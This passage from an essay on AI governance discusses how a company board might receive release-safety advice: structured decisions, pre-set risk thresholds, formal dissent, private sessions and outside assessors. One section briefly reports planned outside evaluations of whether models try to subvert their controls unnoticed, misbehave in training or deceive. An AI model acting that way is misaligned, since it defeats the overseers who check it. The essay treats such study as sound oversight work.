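Separate views can be valuable even if each director is a worse judge than the staff. Suppose each of five directors has a 70% chance of making the correct choice, meaning the one the board would make if it knew the true risk. If the other four follow whoever speaks first, the board is right 70% of the time. If they decide independently and take a majority vote, it is right about 84% of the time. That is better than following staff who are right 80% of the time, but worse than following staff who are right 90% of the time. The 84% figure is optimistic, because directors who have read the same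 memo will tend to make the same mistakes.

Daniel Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a fuller version in *A Structured Approach to Strategic Decisions* (2019). Decision-makers first list the few assessments that the choice depends on. For a release, these might be the chance of a serious incident, the harm it would do, how easily the company could withdraw the model, and the good the release would do. People then assess each item independently, from the facts. The board discusses the release as a whole only after going through every item. Otherwise, a director who is already keen on the model may see 4% as small and the safeguards as strong.

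The best evidence offered for the protocol comes from hiring, where interviewers who rate separate traits before judging a candidate overall predict job performance better than those who hold an unstructured conversation. Employers can check this against the later performance of many recruits, but a board decides on a few releases a year and rarely learns whether it was right. The protocol is therefore reasonable for a board to try, but it is not proven for boards.

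Directors who write down their views before hearing the recommendation may not defer to it any less. In *Pushing Away from Representative Advice* (2015), Christina Rader, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick found that people who saw advice before forming an estimate ended up close to it less often than people who estimated first. The more certain benefit is that the board can see afterwards who changed their minds. The main drawback, apart from the hour it takes each director, is that a director who has committed herself on paper may be reluctant to change her mind when she should. The board can reduce this reluctance by keeping the notes private until after the vote.

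### What should go on which page?

Directors can form a view before reading the staff's recommendation only if the memo keeps it separate. Staff can put the risk estimate on one page, the options on another, and the recommendation on a third, along with the risk threshold it assumes. A director can then stop after the first two pages. This mainly helps when a recommendation contains a hidden value judgement, because a director who disagrees with the staff's risk threshold can set aside the recommendation and still use the estimate and options.

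Stating the limit also lets readers check the staff's reasoning. In the invented case, the staff accept a risk of up to 3% and recommend holding the model. But release to vetted customers carries a 2% risk, so their limit rules out only full release. If they still want a hold, they must have another reason, and the board should hear it.

Separate pages are easy to produce, but they don't make the first two pages neutral. Staff can still reveal their preference by describing one option in more detail than the others, or by calling the 4% "troubling". The evidence for separating information from the recommendation is also limited. The students in Dalal and Bonaccio's study liked getting both, but that doesn't show that separating them would improve a decision.

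### Can the board fix its limit in advance?

A board that sets its limit after seeing the estimate can always find the estimate acceptable. If it has written down a limit of 6% beforehand, it has to admit changing its mind to accept a higher estimate.

In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) recommend setting thresholds with a margin of safety, and with help from governments, academics and civil society. A board that would accept 6% but knows that estimates can easily be two points too low might release only when the estimate is 4% or less. The model in the invented case would narrowly pass. As evidence, Newman and colleagues cite a survey in which AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures for reducing systemic risks from AI. Some experts added that the thresholds might work only if legitimate third parties set them. The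 survey records what experts expect and does not test whether thresholds have reduced risk in practice.

OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds measure what a model can do, not how much risk may remain after safeguards. In 2024 the company promised a framework with "clearly defined success criteria for model launches", according to SD Times' *OpenAI announces changes to its safety and security practices*. The framework it published the following year does not set a probability of harm above which OpenAI would not release a model.

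A company can also change its own thresholds. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, as long as the overall level of risk doesn't increase. A board needs some flexibility, because it may learn that an incident would be much worse than it had assumed. But it could require any change to wait until the next release, unless the change makes the threshold stricter.

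The other danger is that everyone knows the limit. If it is 4%, a product team will look hard for mistakes in an estimate of 4.5% and leave an estimate of 3.5% alone. Over several releases, the estimates could collect just below the limit even if nobody lies. The board can look for this pattern and ask staff to submit their test plan before they see any results.

### How should disagreement reach the board?

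A single recommendation can hide disagreement among the people who wrote it. Staff can report how many of them disagreed and attach a short statement written by the dissenters, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff may do with the president. This adds a page and may reduce the staff's influence. The FDA went against divided committees more often than united ones, so staff who want the board to follow them have a reason to settle their differences in private. A rule that every memo must include the vote would remove that temptation, or at least make it harder to act on.

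NASA has a more formal procedure. Under its rules for space flight programs, people can agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, the two sides write a joint document with the facts they agree on and each side's position, reasons and recommendation. They then present it together to the next level of management. A dissenter who is still unsatisfied can appeal again, as far as the administrator.

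The joint document fixes a weakness seen before the Challenger launch, when an objection passed through managers who could alter or drop it. It also gives the manager's side a fair hearing, which an e-mail straight to the top would not. NASA's middle option makes it respectable to object without appealing, as O'Connor and Scolese did before STS-121. But somebody still has to start the process, and a junior engineer may be afraid to. No study seems to have compared decisions made with and without the procedure, so the main argument for it is that it addresses failures that investigators had documented.

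If nobody objects, the board can assign someone to argue against the recommendation. Charles Schwenk (1990) pooled experiments on this technique, known as devil's advocacy, in *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*. Decision-makers who heard an expert's advice and a critique of it did better than those who received only the advice, much as a board receives a memo. Schwenk found no such clear advantage for dialectical inquiry, in which someone develops a complete rival plan from opposite assumptions. Most of this research took place in laboratories, where the experimenters knew what a good answer looked like.

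In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers (2001) compared people who sincerely held a minority view with three versions of a devil's advocate, and found that sincere dissent was better than all three at stimulating the group's thinking. Nemeth and other colleagues reported in the same year that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

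The two findings are compatible, since an assigned critic can be better than none but less useful than someone who actually disagrees. A board should first ask whether anyone on the safety or product team disagrees with the recommendation, and invite that person to speak. If nobody comes forward, it should assign someone to argue against the recommendation, but it shouldn't assume that this alone is a thorough test.

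### Should the board reply in writing?

A written reply from the board would give staff the feedback that the British government's Covid-19 scientists seldom got. Directors would also find it harder to dismiss advice without reading it.

Many proposals would require the board to reply only when it departs from the advice, which gives it a reason to agree. Disagreeing takes longer than agreeing and creates a document that a plaintiff may one day read. A lawsuit is a realistic worry. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the company's culture put growth and rapid development above safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

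A company's board should have to reply to every recommendation, including those it accepts. US law sets a similar rule for the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and can only recommend changes. The secretary of transportation must respond to each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A company's board could write a paragraph on each release, stating which option it chose and whether it disagreed with staff about the facts or the limit. Banks that record their risk officers' objections already have part of such a record.

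### Should directors meet staff without management?

A head of safety may soften her advice if the chief executive is in the room. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies' outside directors to meet regularly without management, and their audit committees to meet separately with internal auditors. A board's safety committee could meet the head of safety alone before every major release, and sometimes meet the people who ran the tests.

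The private sessions need to be routine, because if staff had to ask for one, the request would reveal a dispute with the chief executive. Executives can't correct a mistake they don't hear about, so directors should put any serious criticism to them afterwards without naming who made it, though in a small team the executives may guess. There is little direct evidence that private sessions improve decisions, but they are easy to hold, and one might have helped before the Challenger launch.

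### Can one group estimate the risk and another recommend?

Staff who want a hold have a reason to inflate the estimate that supports it. A company can weaken this incentive by having one team estimate the risk and another recommend what to do. OpenAI's rules already come close to this separation, since staff write the reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and the Safety Advisory Group makes the recommendation.

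In 1983 the US National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* advised regulators to keep assessing a risk distinct from deciding what to do about it, but advised against moving the assessment to a separate organisation. The people who assess a risk need to know which options the regulator is considering, and regulators need to understand the weak points in the assessment.

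If one team produces the estimates and another writes the recommendation, the recommenders will know the evidence less well, and may write "4%" where the estimators wrote "2% to 7%". The estimators should therefore check how the recommendation uses their figures. Separating the teams also can't make the estimators indifferent to the decision, because those who think the model is dangerous will still think so when someone else writes the recommendation.

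### Can OpenAI's outside assessors recommend a decision?

OpenAI has also brought in outside estimators. On 16 November 2026, it announced agreements with four organisations whose staff will examine its models and safeguards. According to the published descriptions, the assessors' job is to report. OpenAI says outside assessors provide additional evidence that helps inform deployment decisions, which is an input role in RAPID terms.

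The four have different tasks:

- Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports with its methods, conclusions and limitations.
- METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and reward. It can set its own priorities within that run.
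- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December judging the quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will monitor training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so its work is closer to technical help than to advice for directors.

Transluce has the clearest route to the board. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says the Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings, while OpenAI can request redactions from the public version. The public report also can't include results on models OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The pilot's terms don't include a request for a recommendation on a release, but they don't forbid one, so a director who has read the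 findings could ask what Transluce would do.

Transluce would probably be wise to answer cautiously for now, because it will have studied OpenAI's tests, not the whole case for or against releasing a model. Zvi quotes OpenAI as saying that a follow-up the two organizations plan for early 2027 would also cover how test results inform release decisions. That would give Transluce a better basis for an opinion.

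The assessments may also come at the wrong time for a release decision. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier exercise, assessed companies rather than individual models, and METR designed it to be repeated periodically instead of before each release. A board can learn from such a report whether its company's monitoring is weak in general, but it still needs separate advice on whether to release a particular model.

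Critics doubt that the new assessors will see enough. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI approves many of the assessors and can choose which employees they speak to. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can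 ask to speak to other employees.

Some of these limits matter less if the committee knows about them. Transluce will publish what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security flaw, as long as the directors hear about it immediately. The limits on conversations are harder to excuse, because an employee who knows about a danger that no document mentions would have to let the company know she was talking.

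### Who should appoint and dismiss the adviser?

Outside assessors don't depend on OpenAI's chief executive for their jobs, though they do depend on the company for access. The Safety Advisory Group is less independent, since the chief executive's office appoints its members for one-year terms. Members advise the chief executive, who can decline to renew any member who recommends against a release the chief executive wants.

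In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier consider a body that could advise a company's directors, review its releases or even delay them. They point out that directors often work part-time and rely on management for information, so directors need an independent ally inside the company. They think this body would reduce risk more easily if it could communicate directly with the directors, ideally through a risk committee. The directors would also need the expertise and the will to act on what they heard.

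Independence of this kind doesn't guarantee influence. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board on AI and policing, and nine of the ethics board's eleven members resigned. They were free to object but had no right to be heard before the announcement, and a safety adviser needs both.

Under European banking law, a bank may not remove its head of risk without prior approval from the directors who supervise management. An AI company could similarly require its board's safety committee to approve the appointment, pay and removal of the head of safety. The chief executive could still propose a change, but would have to explain it to directors who had read the head of safety's memos.

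This makes the head of safety depend on the committee for her job instead of on the executives, so she may start telling the committee what it wants to hear, and executives may become more guarded with her. Schuett and colleagues also warn that other teams might assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on an ethics board to do it. Even so, a board that wants candid advice about its executives' plans shouldn't let those executives dismiss the adviser on their own.

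### The memo, rewritten

For the invented 4% case, the arrangements above favor a memo that gives findings, options and a recommendation in a fixed order. The added details are also invented.

In one example, a board receives a four-page paper on whether to release a model. On page 1, the evaluation team estimates a 4% chance of a serious incident within a year of full release. Its three methods gave 2%, 4% and 7%, and it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that better tests would put the risk above 6%. A typical serious incident would shut down several hospitals for a day, and most of the people harmed would not be the company's customers. The team has not tested how the model behaves when many copies work together. Page 2 lists the options and has been checked by a colleague who has not worked on the model. Full release carries the 4% risk. Release to vetted business customers only would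 lower the risk to 2% but lose most of the first year's revenue. Holding for three months carries almost no risk in that time, but a rival may release first. Cancelling the model would remove its risk and its benefit. The board members write down their choice and reason before they turn to page 3, where the safety group recommends release to vetted customers only. The group would not accept a risk above 3%, because most of the people exposed to it have not agreed to it. It notes that full release is within the 6% limit the board set before the tests, and would support full release if further work brought the estimate below 3%. Five members of the group agree with the recommendation, one would release in full, and one would hold until the group has tested many copies together. Their own statements are attached. On page 4, the board records its choice and its reasons for accepting or rejecting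 the estimate and the safety group's limit.

A board that keeps to its 6% limit can read all of this and still release the model in full. If it does, the staff will see from page 4 that the directors believed their estimate but disagreed with them about how much risk to accept.
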